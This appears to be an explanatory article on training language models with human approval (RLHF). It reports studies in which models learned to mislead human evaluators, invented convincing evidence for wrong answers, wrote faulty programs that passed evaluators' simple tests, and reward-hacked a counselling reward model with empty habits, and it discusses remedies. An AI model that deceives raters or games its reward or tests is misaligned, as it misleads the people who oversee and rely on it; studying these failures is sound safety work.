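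Approving a system based on ratings is especially risky if the supplier controls the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. Whoever approves a system should therefore test the model independently of its explanations.

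### Training on approval

Developers have used human approval to train language models for years, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, and a second program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments. The developers then adjust the language model many thousands of times to favor answers that the reward model scores highly.

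*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that online workers missed more factual errors in assertively worded answers. Factual errors also lowered the overall quality scores they gave much less than refusals to answer did. Training on such scores rewards a model more for sounding sure than for getting facts right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) then tested the effect on human evaluators. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer, and to write computer programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

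| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed after training, but the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the stories. Their faulty programs also passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote more often than before.

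*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination on ICLR Blogposts, found serious flaws in the set-up. The software cut the stories so short that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and the reward model did not see the stories at all. The language model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have rewarded it for doing so. With full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one setting retested. The re-examination did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the training for the programming task.

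The 2024 figures are therefore better evidence about the narrower case in which whoever gives the reward cannot check the answer, and a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. A doctor who rates an AI's written report without seeing the scan is in much the same position as that reward model.

In a later and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced factual accuracy. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour. Both studies treat persuasion as the goal, though, whereas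 a doctor who rates an explanation is not asking to be persuaded.

### When the raters are experts

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report the closest test with specialists in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward score rose throughout training, but scores on a separate benchmark of mental health conversations rose at first and then fell.

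| Benchmark score | At its best | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 |
| Communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 |

Most of the damage was to communication. For example, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Clinical accuracy fell only slightly, and some of that fall may be due to chance, because the first column shows the best of many measurements.

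Expert preferences did not stop the model from learning empty habits. But the rising score only predicted what psychologists would prefer, and they might well have objected to a counsellor who starts most replies the same way. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can misrepresent experts, not that the experts were fooled. The benchmark also only estimates quality. Experts may be hard to imitate partly because they disagree, and Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' answers, even with a shared scoring guide.

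### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to reward correctness wherever someone can check it. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correct answers instead of approval, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. If the team in the invented example could measure soundness and chose explanations on that alone, it would gain 1.54 points in the first round instead of 1.09, and 0.31 in each later round instead of 0.06. It could still use ratings to choose between versions that do equally well on checked cases.

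For tasks without checkable answers, such as counselling, Baldo and colleagues tried penalties that change during training. Every few steps, another language model looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes a penalty for them. Late in training, the overall benchmark score was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without them, and clinical accuracy was 3.73 and 3.54 respectively. Common bad habits became rarer but did not disappear. Retraining the reward model on the habits already found was not enough to stop the problem.

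Two other approaches look promising. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* reports that models became better behaved and more persuasive with a combination of guidance on acceptable strategies, a better starting point and a reward that took alignment into account. So models can become more persuasive without becoming less honest. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* flags answers that look unlike those in the training data. It flagged the wrong maths answer, but probably because of its unusual format, so it might miss a wrong answer in the usual format.

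Raters can also check an answer's claims before rating it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters used online research, an AI fact-checking assistant or both to classify each sentence of an answer as accurate, inaccurate, disputed or unsupported. This takes longer than giving one overall score, but a rater who has to look up each claim has less reason to judge it by its tone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a version of this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% otherwise.

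When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they found no source supporting the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they found one. They therefore saw support for the AI's wrong answer in almost half of these 48 cases. These numbers are small, and some physicians may have judged the sources favourably because the answer had already convinced them. The study also can't show how much the sources contributed to the gain in accuracy, because no group saw the AI's answer without them. A hospital that collects such ratings would still need reference answers for a sample of cases to find out how often its own physicians see support for wrong advice.
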